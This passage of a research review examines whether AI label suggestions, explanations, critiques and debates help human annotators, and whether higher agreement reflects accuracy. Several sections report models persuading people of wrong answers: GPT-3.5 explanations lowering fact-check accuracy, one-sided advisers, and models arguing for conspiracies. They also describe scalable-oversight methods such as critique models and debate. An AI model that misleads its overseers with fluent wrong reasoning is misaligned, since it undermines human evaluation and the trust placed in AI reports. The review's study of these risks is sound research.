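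Beck, Eckman and colleagues had surveyed some of the workers a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. Workers also corrected fewer values when they had to type in the correct value. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, and neither did showing three wrong suggestions at the start.

### Why the results differ

The conclusions of these studies conflict more than their data do. Crowd workers, policy experts and students each accepted about 70% of the suggested labels. The studies differ most in the quality of the suggestions and the standard the researchers used to judge the result.

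| Study | Source of the suggestions | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, working from a codebook | Labels from unassisted crowd workers |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4, working from topic definitions | Labels from unassisted experts |
| Beck, Lee and colleagues | BERT, trained on the project's expert labels | Expert labels |
| Zouhar and colleagues | GPT-4, shown one example | Planted errors and separate professional annotations |
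| Riley and colleagues | GPT-4 and a trained Gemini model | False marks and separate human-only annotations |

If a study measures assisted labels against unassisted ones, any influence from the model looks like bias, even when a suggestion corrects an annotator's oversight. Comparing them with expert labels can reveal a benefit, but only if the suggestions on the test items are about as good as they will be in normal use. In the student experiment, the suggestions were far better than they would be in normal use.

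Suggested labels also differ in whose interpretation they reflect. A model trained on a project's expert labels passes on the experts' interpretation, which is what a team wants inexperienced annotators to learn. GPT-4, given only a codebook, has to fill any gaps in the definitions itself, and its interpretation then spreads to everyone who sees its labels. Schroeder and colleagues suspect this happened with "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's F1 against unassisted workers was 0.20. Interpretations that only a few annotators would have chosen can disappear in the same way.

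Some suggestions are easier to check than others. A translator can compare a marked passage with the original, but whether a speaker was "basing decisions on data" depends on how broadly the annotator reads the phrase. How suggestions are displayed seems to matter less than how easy they are to check, though highlighted labels produced full consensus more often than suggestions in text. Beck, Eckman and colleagues varied the accuracy of the suggestions while keeping the task and display the same, but only for the first three tables, to see whether early mistakes changed how workers treated later suggestions. None of these studies compared clearly better and worse suggestions throughout a task, so it remains uncertain how much the quality of suggestions matters by itself.

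When suggestions and annotators are both already accurate, showing the suggestions may save time but improve little else. In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 46 professional annotators into two groups to classify comments on social media. One group saw answers pre-selected by a Llama model trained on earlier labels, along with its confidence in each. That group was 12% faster, and accuracy was nearly the same, at 96.5% with suggestions and 96.3% without. Accuracy was lower with suggestions on one rare label, "informative or insightful", where auditors confirmed 40% of its uses, compared with 62.5% without suggestions.

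Other studies also found that suggestions save time. In *AnnoABSA*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) report that expert annotators finished about 30% faster with suggestions when recording which features of a product or service a review praised or criticised. This work involves selecting phrases and filling in several fields, so a good suggestion saves many clicks. Schroeder's workers only had to tick boxes, and reading the suggestions may have taken longer than ticking them.

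A team can avoid anchoring annotators' first labels by collecting them before showing the model's suggestions, as the *WhoSaidIt* project did. These labels then provide an independent measure of agreement, and the suggestions can still help annotators catch omissions afterwards. But this order loses most of the time savings, since annotators have to read and label every text unaided first.

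## Do a model's explanations and critiques help annotators or persuade them of errors?

A suggested label alone gives an annotator no reason to believe it. Explanations and critiques add reasons, evidence or a list of faults, which can point annotators to something they would have missed but can check themselves. But a model can also write fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and these may convince an annotator who can't check them.

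Most experiments on explanations and critiques measured accuracy, faults found or speed, so they provide little direct evidence about whether this guidance makes annotators agree more.

### Explanations and evidence in fact-checking

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to decide whether claims were true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool people. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, using the ten Wikipedia passages most relevant to each claim.

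Accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with an explanation. Workers needed about 2.5 minutes per claim to read the passages and only one minute to read an explanation, so explanations look like the better choice. But only 78% of the explanations reached the right answer, and accuracy depended heavily on whether they did:

| Help shown to the worker | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
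|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both "true" and "false" | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Workers did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. The rows without a single explanation cover the same two sets of claims. The figures in the last column are rough because they come from only about 70 judgements per group.

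Workers spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so they don't seem to have grown suspicious. They could check an explanation's logic but not its facts, and when they did reject a wrong one, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. Workers who also had the passages could check the facts, but they did no better than workers with the passages alone and took slightly longer.

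Showing workers explanations for both sides of a claim protected them from the model's wrong answers but lost much of the benefit of its right ones. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote two explanations about the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. One supported the claim, and the other correctly put Torre fifth. A worker who saw only the explanations could not tell which ranking was wrong.

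Si and colleagues do not report agreement, but a wrong explanation could raise it by pulling workers towards the same error. If all these claims were equally misleading, two workers with 35% accuracy would give the same answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for two unaided workers. The majority of five such workers would be wrong on about 76% of the claims, compared with 52% without help.

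*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested more kinds of help on a more realistic task. Crowd workers checked sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini models. For each sentence, an AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while unaided workers averaged 75.1%.

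The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident, where it was only 60.5% accurate. One group of workers had no help, and nine other groups saw different parts of the checker's output. Accuracy was significantly higher, in the statistical sense, only for workers who saw the search results and selected quotations without reasoning or a verdict. They scored 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for the unaided group.

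When the checker was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was about the same with quotations (64.0%) as without (61.5%). The unaided figures for the two cases imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, not 69.3%, so at least one of these figures may be wrong. Workers who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, even though the instructions warned workers that a verdict could be incorrect.

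The quotations no longer made a clear difference once workers had gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score now lowered accuracy. A team that tests an assistant on new annotators may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

Jain and colleagues did not report agreement either, but one of their results bears on it. In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, individual workers who saw quotations were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right 84.5%. Voting would not have helped if they had all made the same mistakes, so people who read the same evidence evidently still disagreed fairly often. The groups that saw verdicts, where shared errors are more likely, had too few ratings per sentence for the same comparison.

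### Explanations when there is no fact to look up

Annotators can't look up whether a tweet is hateful, so they can judge an explanation only by how reasonable it sounds. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and also why it was not, whatever its original label. The original annotators had split 2–1 on half of these tweets. The researchers then recruited 2,400 people to rate how hateful the tweets were, from 1 to 5. Three people rated each tweet in each condition, and different people took part in each round. These are the average ratings with GPT-3's shorter explanations:

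| Explanation shown | Tweets originally labelled not hateful | Tweets originally labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

For tweets originally labelled not hateful, the average differed by 0.91 points depending on which explanation annotators saw. Since GPT-3 wrote both explanations on request, this gap measures persuasion rather than information about which answer is right. Showing both explanations left the averages almost unchanged.

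Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if its majority label differed from the one in the round without explanations. But three new people can easily produce a different majority on a disputed tweet, even without an explanation. A second group without explanations would have shown how often this happens.

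The study did not measure agreement, but it gives the individual ratings for one example, a tweet telling readers to ban the Nazis before worrying about what the writer tweets. Without an explanation, three people rated it 2, 2 and 4. With an explanation of why it was not hateful, the ratings were 2, 1 and 1, and with a longer, step-by-step version all three were 1. With an explanation of why it *was* hateful, they were 4, 1 and 4. This is only one tweet, but it illustrates that an explanation can increase or reduce agreement, depending on which label it supports.

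Presenting both sides also works only if people read both. When the two explanations were long, 69 of 300 raters didn't scroll far enough to see all of the text.

### Critiques for people who judge model answers

Chatbot developers are particularly interested in critiques because they train models on human ratings, and raters miss faults. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report, raises the concern that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

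In early experiments at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in summaries, which they describe in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Annotators then listed as many flaws as they could find, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. Annotators found 27% of the planted flaws on their own and 45% with critiques.

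Annotators may also have accepted false critiques, so the people who had planted the flaws judged whether each reported fault was valid. The valid share was 73% without critiques and 71% with them. That is reassuring, but annotators with critiques reported more faults of both kinds. Based on the published figures, valid faults rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. Saunders and colleagues could not measure agreement between annotators because only one person reviewed each summary in each condition.

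Finding more faults does not necessarily lead to better judgements. In an earlier experiment, the researchers asked people to compare answers and used the judgement of five unaided people as the reference. Critiques written by humans brought a single annotator's choices significantly closer to the reference, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance.

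In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code rather than of summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience wrote reviews, either from scratch or starting from CriticGPT's comments. The assisted reviews covered serious problems more fully than the unaided ones, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT's own reviews contained even more of these. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

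Some of CriticGPT's comments are easy to verify. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in "/safedir", but it just checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which a programmer can confirm in seconds by trying "/safedir2". An invented bug in an unfamiliar library takes much longer to rule out, and the contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge to do so.

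Critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct one of two solutions to hard programming contest problems. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. The critiques came from an early version of the critic that often missed the bugs, so the contractors had little to verify.

McAleese and colleagues also re-examined ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and marked it down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critiques seem to have made second contractors less likely to agree with the first. Part of the gap comes from selection, though, because the 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT reported a problem. Nobody independently checked which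 contractor was right.

The study did measure agreement among people who compared critiques with one another. They often disagreed about which critique was better when the code was an ordinary low-rated answer. They agreed more when someone had planted a bug in the code and written a description of it. The code also differed between the two cases, so the description may not explain the whole gap. But people also agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on broader questions, such as whether it was comprehensive. As with the specific questions in the LMUnit experiment, people seem to agree more easily when they have something definite to look for.

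### Opposing arguments and first answers

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round version, in which workers saw two full outputs from the checker with opposite verdicts. Seeing both outputs didn't help workers when the checker was right or harm them when it was wrong, and they may have ignored the outputs.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that longer debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 helped human judges answer questions about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The researchers aimed for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Judges answered a question, read three rounds of debate and answered again, and their accuracy rose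 from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single Claude adviser that argued for one answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The evidence that debate works better than a single adviser is weaker than it appears from these figures. The percentages correspond to 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the final accuracies differ by 9 points, which could be due to chance with groups of this size. The researchers also assigned the single adviser the wrong answer half the time, so judges who trusted it completely would have scored 50%, compared with 78% for workers who trusted every explanation in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

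*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had similar results on claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Debate also led fewer judges to abandon a correct answer. Like Carro's experiment, this study measured accuracy rather than agreement.

In both experiments, all judges, including those with a single adviser, gave a first answer before they saw any arguments. Answering first was evidently not enough to make one-sided advice useful. It may still have reduced the harm, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which it made people rely less on wrong advice. Measuring the effect here would have required a group that saw the arguments before giving any answer. Recording first answers also lets researchers see who changed their mind and in which direction.

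Better models will make fewer mistakes, but their wrong explanations may be more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which stronger one-sided advisers won more agreement from judges and so made them less accurate. Outside annotation, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Several leading models could substantially raise or lower average belief, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage.

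### Sending disputed labels to experts

A team can avoid the risk of persuasion by using the model only to select texts for a second look. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) did this with 640 texts from four existing datasets, whose labels record whether a text, such as a summary, is factually consistent with its source. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 relabelled all the texts. Where the models' combined label differed from the original, two experts from among the paper's authors labelled the text without seeing the original label or the models' answers. Neither expert had worked on the original labels.

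The experts first worked separately, then discussed the texts on which they differed. The paper reports their agreement on 222 texts:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 75.7% | 93.2% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.486 | 0.851 |

These percentages mean that disagreements fell from 54 to 15, so at least 39 labels must have changed. Of the changes, 69.3% were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one expert had found an inconsistency that the other had missed. This direction makes sense because an expert who has spotted a contradiction can point to it for the other to check against the source, while an expert who found nothing wrong has no comparable evidence to show.

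The rise in kappa came from two people talking to each other, since the models had no part in the discussion. The discussion also means their final labels are no longer independent, so 0.851 can't be compared with agreement between people who work alone.

Across the four datasets, the experts sided with the models in about 46% of the disputes, ranging from 28% for paraphrases to 62% for dialogue. If the experts were right, replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would have introduced more errors than it removed. But when the models' confidence was above 95%, the experts sided with them more than two-thirds of the time. A team with little expert time could start with the most confident disagreements.

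*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a smaller check of the same kind. Its researchers reread 46 texts on which GPT-4o or o3-mini had disagreed with the original annotators, and attributed a significant share of the disagreements to annotator errors. In both studies, the researchers rechecked only disputed texts, so any error that a model shared with the original annotators stayed in the data and counted as a correct answer for the model. Correcting only disputed labels can therefore raise a model's measured accuracy but never lower it. To estimate how many shared errors remain, the experts could also relabel a random sample of the undisputed texts, mixed in with the disputed ones so that they don't know which are which.

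## Does higher agreement mean more accurate labels?

Teams often take a higher kappa as a sign that annotators are making fewer mistakes, which is reasonable if they make their mistakes independently. When two people work alone and each is usually right, most of their matching labels are correct. But a shared source of mistakes, such as a model's suggestion, can lead both to the same wrong label.

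### Why annotators have to be independent

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff requires that agreement be measured among annotators who do not communicate about the task and who rely only on the same written instructions. Krippendorff warns that teams inflate agreement when they recruit close acquaintances, give thorough but undocumented training, or let annotators discuss how to interpret the instructions or settle doubts by consensus. The resulting figure no longer shows whether new annotators could reproduce the labels. Even when the requirements are met, Krippendorff considers agreement weaker evidence than accuracy, which is measured against a trusted standard, but such standards are rarely available.

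Guidelines that a model has rewritten can meet these conditions, since a new annotator could read them too. Suggested labels and explanations cannot, because they give all the annotators the same extra information about each text, as if everyone had asked the same colleague for an opinion. The query-specific questions in the LMUnit experiment are a borderline case. They are written instructions, but Krippendorff wants teams to develop instructions without reference to the texts that annotators will label.

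*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* puts the usual inference in formal terms: given its first assumption, higher agreement implies a lower error rate for each annotator. The assumption is that an annotator chooses the correct label with probability $1-e$ and, when wrong, is equally likely to choose any of the other labels. If two such annotators also err independently, and there are $K$ labels, they agree on this share of the texts:

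$$A = (1-e)^2 + \frac{e^2}{K-1}$$

Here $(1-e)^2$ is the chance that both annotators are right, and the fraction is the chance that both make the same mistake. As long as annotators do better than guessing, $A$ rises as $e$ falls, so a team can infer accuracy from agreement. But the formula holds only if the annotators' errors are independent, and the paper's assumption covers only how one annotator errs, not whether two annotators err on the same texts.

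The paper does allow for shared errors when it compares a model's labels with people's. It writes the rate at which they match as:

$$R = aT + b + J$$

$T$ is how often the model is right, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the human error rate and the number of labels. $J$ is the extra matching that arises when the model and the people tend to choose the same labels on the same texts, whether right or wrong. If $J$ rises, the model can match people more often without being right more often. A formula for the agreement between two people who have seen the same suggestion needs a similar extra term.

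To check that $J$ was small, the researchers used texts on which three annotators agreed and treated the shared label as correct. The estimate of $J$ was within 0.01 of zero for four of six tasks. However, this check counts a mistake as correct if all three annotators and the model made it, so it can miss the errors that matter most.

The same study illustrates how much agreement can depend on shared habits. Three research assistants who had developed the guidelines together reached an average kappa of 0.61 when labelling the intent behind each line of customer-service dialogues. Three others, who received only the finished guidelines, reached 0.23. The paper treats the first group's labels as the more reliable standard, but under Krippendorff's conditions, 0.23 is the better estimate of how well the written guidelines work.

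On that task, most of the models agreed more with the newcomers' labels than with the developers'. The paper interprets this as a sign that models and newcomers make the same mistakes. It also acknowledges that guideline developers may apply rules they never wrote down, in which case the newcomers and the models may simply have followed the guidelines as written.

### A worked example

Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and "yes" is correct for half of the texts. Each annotator is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and they err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

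$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$$

Each says yes half of the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.50, or 0.16. Many teams would give up at such a low value, yet a vote among five of these annotators works well. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

(There are ten ways to pick the three who are right, and five ways to pick four.)

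Now suppose a model suggests a label for every text and is also right 70% of the time. Each annotator adopts the suggestion with probability 0.6 and otherwise judges the text alone, as before. If the suggestion is right, an annotator is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.88. If it is wrong, only someone who ignores it can be right, and the probability is 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. The results follow from these two numbers:

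- **Individual accuracy:** 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.70.
- **Agreement:** 0.7 × (0.88² + 0.12²) + 0.3 × (0.28² + 0.72²) = 0.73.
- **Kappa:** (0.731 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46.
- **Majority of five:** this is right 98.6% of the time when the suggestion is right and 13.8% when it is wrong, so 0.7 × 0.986 + 0.3 × 0.138 = 0.73.

Kappa has nearly tripled even though no annotator has become better at the task, and the majority vote is right 11 percentage points less often. A vote corrects individual mistakes when correct labels outnumber them, but a shared suggestion makes more of the mistakes fall on the same texts. The share of texts that a given pair of annotators both label wrong rises from 9% to 17%.

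The same steps give the results for better and worse suggestions:

| | No suggestion | Suggestion right 50% of the time | Suggestion right 70% of the time | Suggestion right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 70% | 58% | 70% | 82% |
| Agreement | 58% | 69% | 73% | 77% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Majority of five is right | 84% | 56% | 73% | 90% |
| Individual accuracy implied by kappa, assuming independence | 70% | 81% | 84% | 87% |

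When suggestions are right only half the time, kappa more than doubles, while individual accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.28, or 58%. The last row shows the accuracy a team would infer from kappa if it assumed that annotators were independent. On a balanced task like this one, independent annotators with accuracy $p$ have a kappa of $(2p-1)^2$, so a kappa of 0.39 would imply that each is right 81% of the time.

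Real annotators reject wrong suggestions more often than right ones. Suppose they adopt 70% of the right suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones, so they still adopt about 60% overall. If the model is right 70% of the time, individual accuracy rises from 70% to 76% and kappa reaches 0.48. But the majority vote of five annotators is right only 80% of the time, down from 84% without suggestions. This model would therefore help a team that collects one label per text but hurt one that takes a vote of five.

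The 84% is optimistic because unaided annotators don't err independently either. Several people tend to err together when a text is misleading or a rule is unclear. The loss of accuracy from a shared suggestion could therefore be smaller in practice, but kappa would still not measure it.

### Correcting a parser's output

For decades before chatbots existed, linguists built collections of grammatically analysed sentences by having people correct the output of a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate to one another. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether this practice biased the resulting analyses in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*.

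The annotators were five students with a background in linguistics, two months of training and several months of experience. They marked each word's part of speech, the word it depended on and the type of relation, such as subject or object. The main experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student labelled the words from scratch, a second reviewed those labels, and two others each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a parser had produced the labels.

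This gave three sets of reference labels for the same sentences. Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers on each set, counting a word as correct if the parser had found both the word it depends on and the type of relation:

| Origin of the reference labels | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
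| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels that people made from scratch. Each scored about six or seven points higher against labels that people made starting from its own output, and two or three points higher when they had started from the other parser's output. If the parsers had mainly helped people find the right answers, most of the gain should also have appeared when people started from the other parser's output, but less than half of it did.

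The fifth student judged the differences between the sets without knowing their origin. These judges preferred the label made from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. That share was 74% to 85% when only one parser had proposed the label the reviewer approved, and 52% to 58% when both had. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest showing annotators only the labels on which several parsers agree and leaving the rest blank. A team could try the same with two different language models.

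The comparison of quality is not quite fair, because two people worked on each sentence in the human set and only one on each sentence in the parser-based sets. In a 1993 experiment that Berzak and colleagues set out to extend, part-of-speech labels were instead better when people corrected a program's output than when they worked from scratch. Nobody reviewed the from-scratch labels in that experiment, so the extra review in the later study's human set may explain some of the difference between the two results.

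The 1993 annotators agreed on 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected the program's output. To estimate agreement without a shared starting point, Berzak and colleagues had two students label each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch. Two more students then each reviewed one of the versions. No reviewer saw both versions, so the reviews could remove slips without making the versions more alike in other ways. After review, agreement on parts of speech rose from 94.8% to 95.7%, and agreement on the full grammatical analysis rose from 88.3% to 90.3%.

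The best programs of the time already scored over 97% on parts of speech in standard tests. Berzak and colleagues concluded that these programs had passed the rate at which human annotators agree with each other, and called for closer scrutiny of the tests.

### When judges agree more but match experts no better

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim ran a related test for guidelines, with models in place of annotators. The five judges were GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and three Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Another copy of Opus 5.5 acted as editor. It split each set of guidelines into specific clauses, which the judges applied to a sample of texts. The editor then rewrote the clauses on which the judges had disagreed most, using examples of the disagreements and the judges' reasons, but no human labels.

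Han and Kim also included a control that most studies of guidelines lack. In a separate version, the editor used the same prompt to rewrite the same number of other clauses, chosen at random. If any rewriting by a capable model raises agreement, this version should have raised it too.

They used three existing datasets with human labels: SummEval (summaries of news articles), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR (chat about general topics). They fixed their hypotheses and tests before evaluation. These are the changes from the original guidelines to the version with the disputed clauses rewritten, with 95% confidence intervals:

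| Dataset | Change in alpha among the judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets, so the figures in the last column are not comparable. On SummEval, the judges agreed more with one another but not detectably more with the experts. The changes on HealthBench and USR did not meet the researchers' criteria for an effect after they corrected for running nine tests.

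The random edits had little effect on alpha in SummEval, so the gain came from rewriting the disputed clauses. But agreement with people was slightly higher with the random edits than with the targeted ones on all three datasets. These differences could be due to chance, and Han and Kim caution that failing to detect a change does not show there was none. The interval for SummEval includes a small improvement of up to 0.021.

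This is probably because the editor had evidence of where the judges disagreed but not of which interpretation the experts had in mind. It could settle a dispute either way, and the judges would agree more in both cases. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, got better results with a method that does use human labels. They had a model reason its way to several ratings of each text and kept only the reasoning that led to the human rating. A model then turned the common patterns into more explicit guidelines. With these guidelines, models agreed more both with people and with one another. Zhang and colleagues think the guidelines might also help human raters, but did not test this.

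The explanation should also apply to people, but the size of the effect may differ. Three of the judges came from the same model family as the editor, so the editor may have favoured wording that these models interpret alike. People may skim a longer rule or ignore one that makes no sense to them. The experts had also made their ratings under the original guidelines, so a sensible change to a rule could lower a judge's agreement with the experts.

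The closest human evidence comes from the crowd workers who used the original or revised Cold War guidelines. Their alpha was 0.047 with the original guidelines and 0.355 with the revised ones. If the workers had departed from the researchers' labels independently of one another, the formula from the worked example would predict that 61% and 80% of their labels matched the researchers'. The actual shares were 60.3% and 65.8%, so the prediction is far too high for the revised guidelines. Agreement seems to have risen partly because workers shared answers that the researchers did not give. This is a rough calculation for about 20 people and 20 texts, and mistakes in the researchers' own labels would also widen the gap between the predicted and actual shares.

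### Two hidden sources of agreement

Models can raise agreement even when a project gives its annotators no guidance at all. This happens when researchers count a model's labels as if they came from additional people. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, started from ratings by three experts, who had scored arguments on 15 aspects of quality, such as clarity and relevance. Krippendorff's alpha among the experts was 0.40. The researchers then ran Google's PaLM 2 several times on the same arguments and added each run as another annotator:

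| Annotators included | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.40 |
| Three experts and one PaLM 2 run | 0.37 |
| Three experts and three PaLM 2 runs | 0.44 |
| Three experts and five PaLM 2 runs | 0.50 |

The experts' ratings are the same in every row. Adding a single run lowered alpha, so PaLM 2 agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. Adding more runs raised alpha because the runs were nearly identical, with an alpha of 0.98 among themselves. With five runs, there are 28 pairs of "annotators", of which ten compare PaLM 2 with itself and only three compare two experts. With enough runs, alpha would approach 0.98 regardless of how the experts rated the items.

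Mirzakhmedova and colleagues conclude that models can be valuable additional annotators, but acknowledge that repeated runs may not behave like different people. Adding runs of GPT-3.5 mostly lowered agreement. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) also reports very high agreement between repeated runs of a model, and cautions that this alone does not mean the labels are good. The simplest remedy is to report agreement among the human annotators separately.

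Their study also has a less obvious source of inflated agreement, which involves no model. They had students rate the same arguments. For the 163 arguments with more than three ratings, they kept the three that agreed best, so the students' alpha of 0.37 is higher than three randomly chosen students would have reached.

Crowd workers can also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a model to summarise medical abstracts. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific and estimated that about 30% of summaries came from a model. The suspected summaries resembled one another more than the rest did. Asking workers not to use a model, and also either showing the abstract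 as an image or blocking copy and paste, cut the estimate to about 16%.

More recent figures vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for repeatedly pasting in outside text or admitting to using AI. The flagged participants' written answers were again more alike.

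All three studies looked for model use in written answers, but labelling usually means ticking a box. Annotators then have less to gain from asking a chatbot, but they also have nothing to paste, so the usual signs of model use are missing. In the drone survey, flagged participants answered a multiple-choice question about the instructions correctly 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the others. Current chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that many of the flagged participants used a model for the written questions and clicked through the rest carelessly. That would lower agreement, whereas copying answers from a chatbot would raise it.

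If 30% of the judgements in the worked example secretly came from one chatbot that was right 70% of the time, kappa would rise from 0.16 to 0.24 with no gain in accuracy. In an experiment on guidance, secret chatbot use in the control group would also make the effect of the guidance look smaller than it was. Reference labels from workers who had used a chatbot would favour that chatbot. To prevent such use, Nakamura and colleagues blocked copy and paste and screened for bots. Their workers' alpha was also very low with the original guidelines, so most of them probably had not asked the same model.

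Blocking copy and paste can make answers worse. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and at least 27.5% may still have used a model. A polite request to avoid AI may work better on Prolific, where none of the 50 people who received one were flagged. This could be chance, since only about four of 50 were flagged without the request.

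A labelling project could add a few written questions and record typing and pasting as annotators answer them. In one question, Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball. Of the suspected model users, 80.4% described it as a sphere or spherical, while most other people wrote "round" or "circle".

### How to test whether guidance improves labels

In a sound test, researchers randomly assign new annotators to separate groups. To test rewritten guidelines, they give one group the original version, a second group a version in which a model has clarified the disputed rules, and a third group the control version from Han and Kim's design, in which the same model has edited other rules to about the same extent. If the second and third groups improve equally, the improvement did not come from clarifying the disputed rules. To test suggested labels, they show one group no suggestions, another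 group one model's suggestions, and a third group a different model's, which allows the cross-check that Berzak and colleagues used on parsers.

All groups should label the same texts, and neither the model nor the team should have used these texts to revise the guidelines. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) also requires the texts to be a random sample of the material the project will label. Researchers should decide on any exclusions before they see the labels, which Bibal and colleagues did not do.

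The reference labels are the hardest part. Experts should make them from scratch, without seeing the guidance or the annotators' answers, but they need some rules to follow. If they use the revised guidelines, the comparison favours the revision. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* has this problem because it compared a model's labels under hasty and carefully refined guidelines with labels that people had made under the refined ones. The refined guidelines raised kappa by 0.1 to 0.5, but some of that gain came from the model and the people using the same guidelines.

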